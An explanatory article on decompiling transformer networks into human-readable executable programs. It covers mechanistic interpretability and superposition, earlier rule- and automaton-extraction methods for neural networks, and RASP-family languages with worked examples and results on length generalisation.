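# Decompiling transformers into human-readable executable programs

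## What does it mean to decompile a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong the outputs are, and shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. Each time the network runs on an input, it computes a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last of these give the output.

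In ordinary software, a programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary instructions a processor runs. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training a neural network goes straight from an objective to the parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Decompiling a network means supplying that missing source code by using the network's weights and activations to produce an executable program that computes the same function and that a person can read.

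The term "decompilation" comes from software engineering. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on decompilers built from neural networks, defines it as translating the low-level code of an executable back into something resembling the original source. Unlike a software binary, a trained network usually has no original source. Compiled transformers are the exception, because their weights come from a written program. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that makes them. For all other networks, a decompiled program can be checked only against the network itself.

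### One input, from letters to scores

Most recent decompilation work targets the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A toy example illustrates its parts. The transformer reads a string of a's and b's, in this case `a a b`, and outputs the more frequent letter. The numbers below are much tidier than those training produces.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which here are single letters. The network stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, called the token embedding, and one for each position in the input, called the position embedding. For each token in the text, it adds the token embedding to the position embedding. Let the token embedding for a be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the one for b be (0, 1, 0, 0). Order does not matter in a vote, so let the position embeddings be all zeros. The third position holds the letter b, so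 its vector starts as (0, 1, 0, 0).

That vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer of the transformer reads from and writes to by adding its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any point, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers can avoid overwriting each other by using different parts of the vector.

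An attention head moves information from some positions to others. For position i, it computes a score for every position j up to and including i, using two learned matrices Q and K and the residual vectors y:

s(i, j) = (Q yᵢ) · (K yⱼ)

The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of position j is exp(s(i, j)) divided by the sum of exp(s(i, k)) over all positions k that the head can read. The head then multiplies each yⱼ by a third matrix, V, averages the results according to the shares, and adds that average to the stream at position i. In the toy network Q and K are zero, so all scores are equal and each of the three letters gets a share of 1/3. The matrix V copies the first two numbers of a vector into the last two slots. At the third position the head therefore adds (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3), and the stream there becomes (0, 1, 2/3, 1/3). The last two slots now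 hold the vote count as fractions. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head reads, determined by Q and K, is a separate question from what it copies, determined by V.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next and transforms the information at each position separately. Here it might change the fractions 2/3 and 1/3 into 1 and 0 by adding 1/3 to one slot and subtracting 1/3 from the other. The toy network would get the right answer without the MLP, but most tasks need a step like this.

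Finally, an output matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per token. These scores are called logits. The toy matrix uses only the last two slots of the vector and gives "a" a score of 1 and "b" a score of 0, so the network outputs "a". Real transformers run many heads in parallel and stack many layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and the residual stream of a large model can hold tens of thousands of numbers. Real transformers also rescale the vector before each layer uses it, a step called layer normalisation that the toy network omits.

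### Why the numbers have no names

Anyone who looked inside the toy network could label its four slots within minutes, but trained networks are seldom this easy to label. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a program binary, its architecture to the machine that runs the binary, and its activations to the machine's memory. A reader learns nothing from a line of code such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for. People who reverse engineer software have to work this out without variable names, and sometimes without knowing where in memory one variable ends and the next begins. Olah thinks that identifying the variables and what they stand for is the central task in reverse engineering a network.

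On this view, the goal is to find features. A feature is, roughly, a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in its activation space, though Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give. If each feature had its own slot in the activation vector, the slots would be the variables. But networks can store several features in overlapping directions of one activation vector, which researchers call superposition.

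*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates the set-up, the network compresses a list of features f into a shorter vector x = W f, then tries to rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and a vector of only two numbers, the network at first gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features became sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one feature picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of its neighbour. This cross-talk only does harm when both features are present at once, so packing features together does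 less harm when they are rare, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

A program needs variables, but no single number in a superposed vector represents a variable. *Toy Models of Superposition* hypothesizes that the networks people train in practice noisily simulate larger, much sparser ones. If so, a readable program might have to describe the larger network, and would then have more variables than the real network has neurons.

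### What the program has to do

A decompiled program has to run, it has to agree with the network, and a person has to be able to read it.

Because the program runs, anyone can test whether it agrees with the network by giving both the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Agreement comes in degrees. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) counts an input as a match only if the program and network predict the same token at every position where the network was trained, and requires a match on at least 90% of sampled inputs. Stricter standards include agreement on every input of a stated domain (input-output equivalence) and agreement between the program's steps and the network's internal steps (mechanistic faithfulness).

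Readability is the demand that people tend to forget, because a program can satisfy the others completely and still be worthless as an explanation. Suppose the toy network only ever receives strings of three letters. There are eight of them, so here is a program:

```
answer = {"aaa": "a", "aab": "a", "aba": "a", "abb": "b",
          "baa": "a", "bab": "b", "bba": "b", "bbb": "b"}
def f(s): return answer[s]
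```

It runs, and it agrees with the network on every possible input. It contains no trace of the idea of a majority. With eight rows a reader can stare at the table until the idea appears, but then the reader has done the decompiling. At 21 letters the table has 2,097,152 rows and staring no longer helps. Compare:

```
def f(s): return "a" if s.count("a") > s.count("b") else "b"
```

This is the same function on three letters, it works at any odd length, and it says why.

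The failure also occurs in practice. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to find the most frequent character in a string and translated them into a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The translation of a one-layer model was 56 lines long. That of a four-layer model was 16,201,616 lines long, too long for anyone to read, however faithful it was. They then pruned what made no difference to the predictions, and both programs shrank to three lines, which count the characters, turn the counts into scores, and output the highest-scoring character.

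There is no agreed threshold for when a program counts as readable, and readability depends a lot on who is reading and how much time they have. Olah argues that nobody should expect a short, simple answer for a large network, because even with ordinary software, people eventually understand binaries as big as an operating system only after a great deal of work.

### Circuits, descriptions and code for the same task

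Decompilation is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. Research in this field more often produces circuits. The glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines a circuit as the path through a model's components (attention heads and MLPs) that computes some behaviour. Researchers find one by treating the network as a graph and cutting edges until only those that matter for the behaviour remain. The resulting circuit shows which components matter but not what each of them computes, and it usually holds only for inputs of one length and one template.

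Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a transformer that copies a string in which no token repeats. To choose the next token, the network finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. That occurrence could be anywhere, so a standard circuit connects the prediction to every position in the input, with many redundant edges. Their program uses a single operation, which works for any input length, to find the position whose preceding token equals the current one and fetch the token there. The two methods are still closely related, because the pruning that produces the short program uses techniques from circuit discovery.

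A description in ordinary language is further from decompilation. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that researchers have had GPT-4 write explanations of single neurons and have trained other models to answer questions about activations. Such text can be useful, but nobody can run it, so a mistake in it does not show up as a wrong output. In his own experiment, Ahmed gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. Claude mistook a network that sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal pictures, and concluded that three networks trained on photographs of fast food had been trained on the same well-known animal-and-vehicle dataset. Ahmed had to check the answers claim by claim with scripts, and could not check all of them. These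 were mostly single runs of one model, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

A decompiled program must describe how the network itself does its task. A language model asked to write code for the same task can produce a readable program that runs, but the network may do the task differently or badly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked language models both for programs that play simple video games and for the raw weights of networks that play them. On Breakout, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31, so the program would be a badly misleading account of the network.

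The same team also tried real decompilation. They gave two language-model agents the rules of Breakout and the 20,486 weights of a network that GPT-6 Astra had written to play it, and told the agents not to run the network. Both agents produced Python that chose the network's move in all 49,189 game states tested. They did equally well on networks that scored 14 and 1, and those programs reproduced the bad play, as a decompiled program should. I would not infer much about ordinary networks from this.

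Astra had left about 96% of the weights at zero and used the rest as on/off switches, whereas ordinary training sets nearly all weights to small nonzero values. The agents were decompiling a network built from an explicit plan.

### Motives and routes

The most common reason for wanting a decompiled program is to audit the network. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) complain in *Learning Transformer Programs* that transformers are hard to audit, debug and maintain, and they show that once a network has been converted to Python, people can step through its mistakes with an ordinary debugger. Elhage and colleagues hope that reverse engineering could explain the safety problems of current models and perhaps anticipate those of later ones. Some people want proof as well, because testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A reader of the one-line majority program above, for example, can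 establish what it does on every string. Others want to run the program instead of the network, because it may take less compute and be easier to correct. This only makes sense where a good program exists. When Goworek and colleagues had Astra write weights for recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious rules to encode, its networks averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained one. Other researchers want to know what the network discovered. Theorists had conjectured that some transformers can handle inputs longer than any in training because they have learned a short program, and Huang and colleagues built their method to find out whether these transformers contain such programs.

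There are three main routes to decompiling a transformer. Huang and colleagues start from an ordinarily trained transformer, rewrite it as a program and prune the result. Friedman and colleagues, and more recently *Weights to Code* (2026), constrain the transformer during training so that its finished weights convert directly into code. A third route is to train a second network to do the decompiling. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) argues that because weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does, a model might learn to map them to an interpretation.

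## What did earlier attempts to extract rules from neural networks achieve?

Long before transformers existed, researchers tried to turn small trained networks into lists of if-then rules. Most of these networks were classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as "heart disease" and "no heart disease". *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), which means that if the input x meets the condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets the condition ψ. A set of such rules that covers every input is already a simple program, because a computer can check the conditions and return the conclusion of whichever rule applies.

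*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted the methods into three kinds. Decompositional methods extract rules from individual units and weights. Pedagogical methods run the network on many inputs and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two.

The survey also gave criteria for judging the results, which the web guide *Understanding the data* lists. The first is expressive power, meaning the types of rule a method can produce. The second is translucency, or how far the method examines individual units. The third is the quality of the rules, which covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Accuracy means that the rules get the task right, and fidelity means that they agree with the network. A rule can't do both where the network makes a mistake, and decompilation needs fidelity.

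### Reading rules off the weights

Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method, from *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), is decompositional. Each unit in their networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a number near 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, and near 0 otherwise. For example, a unit A might have a threshold of 3 and five inputs, each 0 or 1. Inputs B, C and D have weights 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and E and F have weights 0.2 and 0.1.

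The older approach searched for every set of inputs whose weights are enough to pass the threshold. Here it finds three rules: B and C, B and D, C and D. The number of rules explodes as units get more inputs. For a unit that needs any 10 of 20 equal inputs, the search would have to list 184,756 of them. Towell and Shavlik's method takes six steps instead:

1. It groups inputs with similar weights, which gives {B, C, D} and {E, F}.
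2. It replaces each weight with its group's average, so B, C and D get 2 and E and F get 0.15.
3. It removes groups that cannot matter. E and F together add at most 0.3, while the first group adds 0, 2, 4 or 6, so E and F can never carry the sum across 3. A second check removes groups that never matter on the training examples.
4. It freezes the weights and retrains the thresholds, because the edits may have shifted when units switch on. Here 3 still works.
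5. It writes the unit as a rule: A is true if 2 × (the number of true inputs among B, C and D) is greater than 3.
6. It simplifies. One true input gives 2 and two give 4, so the rule becomes "A if at least 2 of {B, C, D}".

Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from a network that recognised promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. They had built the network from biologists' rules and trained it on examples. Their method reduced its roughly 3,000 connections to nine rules, while their version of the older search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. They admitted that the nine were "somewhat murky", but the rules clearly showed that the trained network no longer used the biologists' condition about the twist of the DNA helix.

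The rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples in the promoter task and 93% in a second DNA task. On the examples that the network got wrong, however, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time in the promoter task and 31% in the other. A network usually makes few mistakes on its own training examples, so these two figures probably rest on few cases. Still, they suggest that the rules captured the task better than they captured the network's behavior. On the second task, the rules were even more accurate than the network on new examples. Towell and Shavlik attributed this to the pruning, which removed quirks the network had picked up from its training data. Removing them helps someone who wants a classifier, but it hides behavior that someone auditing the network would want to see.

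They also ran a test on an artificial problem with a known rule, that exactly two of six features are present. Expressing this with plain "and" conditions takes 15 rules of six conditions each, but M-of-N needs only "at least two of the six, and not at least three". They trained networks that started from 15 corrupted versions of the rule. With seven of these versions, the network could not learn even its training data. Wherever the extracted rules classified every case correctly, they were also the correct rules.

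The method depends on strong assumptions. Each unit must be nearly fully on or fully off. The network must also be built from rules that give each unit a name, and training must not change the units' meanings much. An ordinary network starts from random weights, so its units have no names, and because of superposition, a single unit may not stand for any one thing.

### Learning rules from the answers

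Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dropped all of these assumptions. Their method, TREPAN, uses the network only to label examples and doesn't use its weights. It then builds a decision tree from the labeled examples, which is a series of questions about the input that ends in a class.

TREPAN first runs the network on its training examples and records the network's answers, ignoring the true labels. It then grows the tree one question at a time, starting wherever a new question could do the most good. To find that place, it scores each unfinished node n of the tree:

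f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.06, so it comes before a node that 5% reach, with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.

Ordinary tree-building runs short of data at this point. Suppose a node in a heart disease tree covers patients over 60 with normal blood pressure. Few of the 303 patients in the heart disease data may fit, so TREPAN generates more patients. It draws a value for each feature at random, according to how common each value is in the training data, while making sure that the invented patient is over 60 and has normal blood pressure. It then runs the network on this patient to get a label. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik had TREPAN consider at least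 1,000 real and invented examples before choosing each question.

TREPAN builds a question by starting with the single yes-or-no condition that best separates the classes. It then tries adding conditions, each time either keeping the number of conditions that must hold or raising it by one, so its questions can also take the M-of-N form. TREPAN ends a branch when it estimates with about 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. It stops growing the whole tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

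They compared the trees with those from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. All figures are for test examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
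| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The trees were also small. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. But on promoters, TREPAN's trees matched the right answer more often than the network's answer, so they too were partly describing the task rather than the network. Another weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature of its invented examples separately, so it can combine values that no real patient has, and the network's answers to such cases still shape the tree.

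### Automata from recurrent networks

*Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) observed that most early methods dealt with feedforward networks, which take in a whole input of fixed size at once. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector of numbers, after each symbol. The natural thing to extract from it is a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states, a table giving the next state for each state and symbol, and a label marking each state as accept or reject.

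The network's state can take endlessly many values, while an automaton needs a short list of states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes how researchers handled this in the 1990s. Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals, treated each resulting box as one state, and followed the network from box to box. That worked for networks with 8 numbers in their state, but 50 numbers with only two intervals each give about a quadrillion boxes. Other researchers collected many state vectors and grouped them with k-means, a clustering algorithm. They had to choose the number of clusters in advance, and choosing too few merges states that behave differently.

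Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, so they did not have to choose the number of states in advance. L* learns an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, it asks whether a given string is in the language. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

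Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of a's and b's that never have two a's in a row. L* begins with membership queries on the shortest strings, and the network accepts the empty string, `a` and `b`. A single accepting state is consistent with all three answers, so L* proposes an automaton that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample `aa`. L* then appends an `a` to each string it has seen. The network accepts the resulting string for the empty string and `b` but rejects it for `a`, so having just read an `a` must be a separate state. After `aa`, the network rejects whatever comes next, so L* adds a third state, which makes the automaton correct.

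Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can test infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately by building a second, cruder automaton from the network's state vectors, starting with all vectors in a single group. They then explore both automata in parallel. If two strings lead to the same group of vectors but to different states of the L* automaton, one of the two automata must be wrong. To find out which, they add an ending to both strings, chosen so that the L* automaton accepts one and rejects the other, and run the network on the results. If the L* automaton is wrong, they have a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, they split the group and start again. The search stops when the two automata agree, although both could still differ from the network.

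This method is eclectic in the 1995 survey's terms because it uses both the network's answers and its internal state. On seven small languages that are standard in this field, it recovered the exact automaton in under two seconds each. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered the exact target language 36 times, with a 30-second limit per run. Omlin and Giles's method could not produce a complete automaton for the networks in the main experiments within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

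The counterexamples were useful in themselves. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method soon found that it also accepted `25.net`. The method never found a good automaton for that network. After 178 seconds, it had produced one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

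Balanced parentheses exposed a different limit, because no finite automaton can count without bound and so none can recognise them at every nesting depth. Each counterexample added one more level, and the automata reached a depth of eight. A program with a counter could express the general rule in a few lines. MIPS, a later system, goes beyond automata and extracts Python from small recurrent networks. Towell and Shavlik had made a similar point about DNA, suggesting that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest.

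### Why small rule sets are hard to find

All of these methods use shortcuts because finding the smallest set of rules for a network is NP-hard. If a network never answers yes, its smallest set of rules for "yes" is empty, so a method that always found the smallest set could also determine whether any input makes a network answer yes. That is at least as hard as determining whether a logical formula can be true, because a small network can encode any formula. A unit that needs 1 of its 3 inputs computes "or", one that needs all of its inputs computes "and", and negative weights provide "not". Determining whether a formula can be true is the original NP-complete problem, and no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

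Even explaining a single answer is hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied the problem of finding a small set of input values that fixes the network's answer with a given probability, whatever the remaining inputs are. Deciding whether a set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. They also showed that there is no reasonable way to approximate the smallest set. These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works on every network, unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. A particular trained network may be much easier to explain.

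Checking a rule can take less computation than finding one. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* checks rules by passing ranges of values through a network instead of single values. In the M-of-N example after step 3, if B and C are 1 and D is anything from 0 to 1, the sum lies between 4 and 6. It is therefore always above 3, which proves the rule "if B and C, then A". Craven and Shavlik objected that Thrun's method could verify rules but not search for concise ones.

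### Deep networks

Decompositional methods had more trouble with deeper networks. According to *Bern2Edge* (2026), DeepRED (2016) works through a deep network one layer at a time, using decision trees to describe the hidden layers. It expresses the output as rules about the last hidden layer, then expresses each condition in those rules as rules about the layer before, and so on back to the input. Substituting the rules into each other rapidly increases their number. If a rule has three conditions and each can be met in four ways, one layer of substitution turns it into 64 rules before simplification.

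*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports that DeepRED and its more efficient successors, including ECLAIRE, typically scale only to very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of input attributes. Stressing this limit helps the paper's case for its own competing method, but exponential growth does support the claim.

Rule extraction is still an active field. The survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) uses the same division into three kinds, thirty years later. Newer methods tend to give less than a full description of the network, or to change the network first. *Prophecy* (2025) looks for rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network predicts this class", and can pass them to Marabou, a tool that tries to prove properties of networks. *Bern2Edge* uses networks with a special kind of activation function whose shape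 suggests where one rule should end and the next begin. *NeuroRule* (2026) uses evolutionary search to look for rule sets without taking the layers apart.

### What each kind gives up

Craven and Shavlik note that TREPAN would also work on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and copies the label of the closest one. They count this as a strength, and for many purposes it is. But if such a classifier and a neural network gave the same answer to every query, TREPAN would produce the same tree for both, although one looks up stored examples and the other computes weighted sums. A pedagogical rule set can therefore match a network's outputs and reveal nothing about how the network works. An auditor who relies on it has no grounds for predicting what the network will do on inputs unlike the ones tested.

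A decompositional rule describes part of a network's internals. For example, "this unit switches on when two of these three inputs are on" describes a single unit, and anyone can test it by setting those inputs. However, the method needs units with interpretable meanings, and the number of rules grows with depth. M-of-N also averages weights, deletes connections and retrains thresholds before extracting rules, so its rules describe a modified copy of the network.

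In the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted with L*, each state is needed to account for the network's outputs on specific strings. But L* always builds the smallest automaton that fits those outputs, so the network may well distinguish internally between strings that lead to the same state in the automaton.

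## How can an algorithm be written in a transformer's own terms?

Finite automata suit recurrent networks, but transformers work on all positions at once, and they had no equivalent until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). The same three researchers had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks.

Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value per input position, just as the residual stream holds one vector per position. The program cannot loop for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It has only a few operations:

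| RASP operation | What it computes | Transformer component |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | the input symbols, and their positions 0, 1, 2, ... | token and position embeddings |
| element-wise operations, such as `indices + 1` | a new value at each position from the values already there | MLP |
| `select(keys, queries, condition)` | a true/false matrix | the shares an attention head computes from Q and K |
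| `aggregate(matrix, values)` | for each row of the matrix, the average of the selected values | the averaging step of an attention head, with V |
| `selector_width(matrix)` | for each row, the number of selected positions | one or two attention heads and an MLP |

`select` builds a matrix in which row i stands for the position that receives information and column j for a position it might come from. The entry is true if the condition holds between key j and query i. For each row, `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions. If those values are 10 and 20, it returns 15, and if only one position is selected, it copies the value there. The attention head of the toy majority network amounts to a `select` that marks every position, followed by an `aggregate`.

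### Reversing "abc"

Weiss and colleagues designed RASP for encoders, which are transformers whose positions can read later positions as well as earlier ones. This makes it possible to reverse a string in two lines:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "abc", `indices` is [0, 1, 2] and `length` is [3, 3, 3], so `length - indices - 1` is [2, 1, 0]. The first position must therefore select the position whose index is 2, and so on:

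| | index 0 (a) | index 1 (b) | index 2 (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| position 0, query 2 | F | F | **T** |
| position 1, query 1 | F | **T** | F |
| position 2, query 0 | **T** | F | F |

Each row selects one position, so `aggregate` copies c, b and a, which gives "cba".

The program has to compute `length`. It puts a 1 at the first position and a 0 everywhere else, averages over all positions, and takes the inverse. For three letters, the average is 1/3, so the length is 3. The whole program needs two layers with one attention head each. The first computes the length and the second does the flip.

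### Counting occurrences

The histogram task labels each item with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. The program is again two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

| | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position 0, query 1 | **T** | F | **T** | F | 2 |
| position 1, query 5 | F | **T** | F | F | 1 |
| position 2, query 1 | **T** | F | **T** | F | 2 |
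| position 3, query 2 | F | F | F | **T** | 1 |

An attention head computes averages, so it cannot output these counts directly. A marker added at the start of the input, which every row also selects, solves this. The head averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. The first row selects the marker and two other positions, so its average is 1/3. An MLP inverts this to get 3, then subtracts 1 for the marker, which leaves 2. The task needs only one layer and one head with the marker, but a second head without it.

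Each `aggregate` needs a head in a later layer than its inputs, so a RASP program gives an upper limit on the size of transformer its task requires. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks, and the best of four runs reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. When they removed one of the two layers from the reversal network, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

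### Where plain RASP is too generous

Parity is the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. It is easy to write in RASP by counting the ones and taking the remainder after dividing by 2. But Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers trained on parity did no better than chance on strings five tokens longer than the training strings.

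Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, list three strong assumptions behind RASP. First, RASP lets a head give some positions no attention, whereas softmax gives every position at least a little. Second, its `select` accepts any condition on two values, but a real head has to compute its scores as dot products. Third, its element-wise operations can be any computable function, which is why the parity program can compute a remainder in a single operation. Tracr, which compiles RASP to real weights, has to restrict the language and fix a maximum input length.

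RASP is also too narrow in some respects. Zhou and colleagues point out that it is poorly suited to numerical algorithms, such as linear regression on examples in the input, and that its attention can only select a position or ignore it. A decompiler needs a language broad enough to express every network it is given, but restricted enough to exclude programs that no standard transformer could run.

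### Three stricter dialects

Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in today's language models. Variables are small integers, and a program can compare two positions or move one step forwards or back, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions. Halving a position, for example, is allowed in RASP but not in RASP-L, because position embeddings that support halving on inputs of length 20 may not support it at length 50. RASP-L is meant to capture the tasks that transformers easily learn to do at every length, but it has no complete formal definition. Parity has no known RASP-L program, but without such a definition nobody can prove that none exists.

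Parity is difficult to write in a transformer's terms because the natural algorithm updates a running answer once per bit, which takes a loop. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds a loop to the architecture by repeating the same layers more times for harder inputs. This improved performance on longer inputs.

The other two dialects have exact definitions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies B-RASP. Every value in B-RASP is true or false, and attention is hard, meaning that each head reads exactly one position. If several positions tie for the best score, the head takes the leftmost or the rightmost. A B-RASP program can check brackets nested at most two deep. It marks every adjacent pair of matching brackets, then checks that each remaining bracket matches its nearest remaining neighbour.

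B-RASP can recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings that can be described with "or", "followed by" and "not", without the star operator, which repeats a pattern any number of times. The set of strings `ab`, `abab`, `ababab` and so on is star-free, because it consists of the non-empty strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither `aa` nor `bb`. B-RASP cannot recognise the set of even-length strings of a's, which is not star-free, although adding position embeddings enlarges the class of languages it can recognise. Yang and colleagues also proved that any hard-attention transformer of this kind can be translated back into B-RASP. This guarantees that such transformers can be decompiled, but the proof does not cover real transformers, which use softmax attention.

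Yang and Chiang's C-RASP replaces `select` and `aggregate` with counting. It combines positions only by counting how many, up to the current one, meet a condition. It can then add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Counting suits softmax because a head that scores all positions equally computes each count divided by the same number, which does not change which of two counts is larger.

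Balanced parentheses defeated the finite automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks, but they are easy in C-RASP:

```
opens(i)      = number of "(" up to i
closes(i)     = number of ")" up to i
bad(i)        = closes(i) > opens(i)
bad_so_far(i) = number of positions up to i where bad is true
accept(i)     = (bad_so_far(i) = 0) and (opens(i) = closes(i))
```

The program's answer is the value of `accept` at the last position. The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, but `bad` is true at the third position, so the program rejects it.

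C-RASP cannot do everything that B-RASP can. One example is the task of accepting strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. A B-RASP head can do this by reading the rightmost letter that is not e. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that C-RASP cannot express this task, even with some added operations on positions. It proved the same for parity, since C-RASP can count the ones but cannot test whether the count is odd. Some of the same researchers later created the dialect D-RASP and translated ordinarily trained transformers into it.

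### How closely C-RASP fits transformers

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that C-RASP captures exactly the languages recognised by transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. A C-RASP program of depth k corresponds to a transformer with k layers. Depth is the number of counts nested inside one another, so the parentheses program has depth two.

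They also proved that more depth always makes more tasks possible. Their example task is recognising strings with an exact number of alternating blocks, such as `aabbba`, which has three. According to the theory, k layers are enough for k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. In training, one-layer transformers scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, and two-layer transformers scored 100% on four and 51% on five.

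The number of variables in a program also corresponds to the width of the residual stream. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) states that a transformer can run a C-RASP program if its residual stream has two numbers for each variable, plus a constant. This is an upper limit on the width needed, because superposition could fit the variables into fewer numbers. A decompiler therefore cannot infer from the width of the stream how many variables to look for.

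### The length generalisation conjecture

Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L to predict length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. They conjectured that a decoder-only transformer (one that produces its output token by token, reading only what came before) is likely to generalise in this way on an algorithmic task if it has been trained to near-optimal performance and three conditions hold:

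1. **Realisability.** A single transformer that works at all input lengths can represent the task's true next-token function.
2. **Simplicity.** This representation is simple, in the sense that RASP-L can express it.
3. **Diversity.** The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program agrees with the task on the training distribution but not outside it.

Later papers often read the conjecture as "if and only if", but it claims only that generalisation is likely if the conditions hold. The experiments also tested tasks with no known program:

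| Task | Known short RASP-L program? | Performance on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | near-perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
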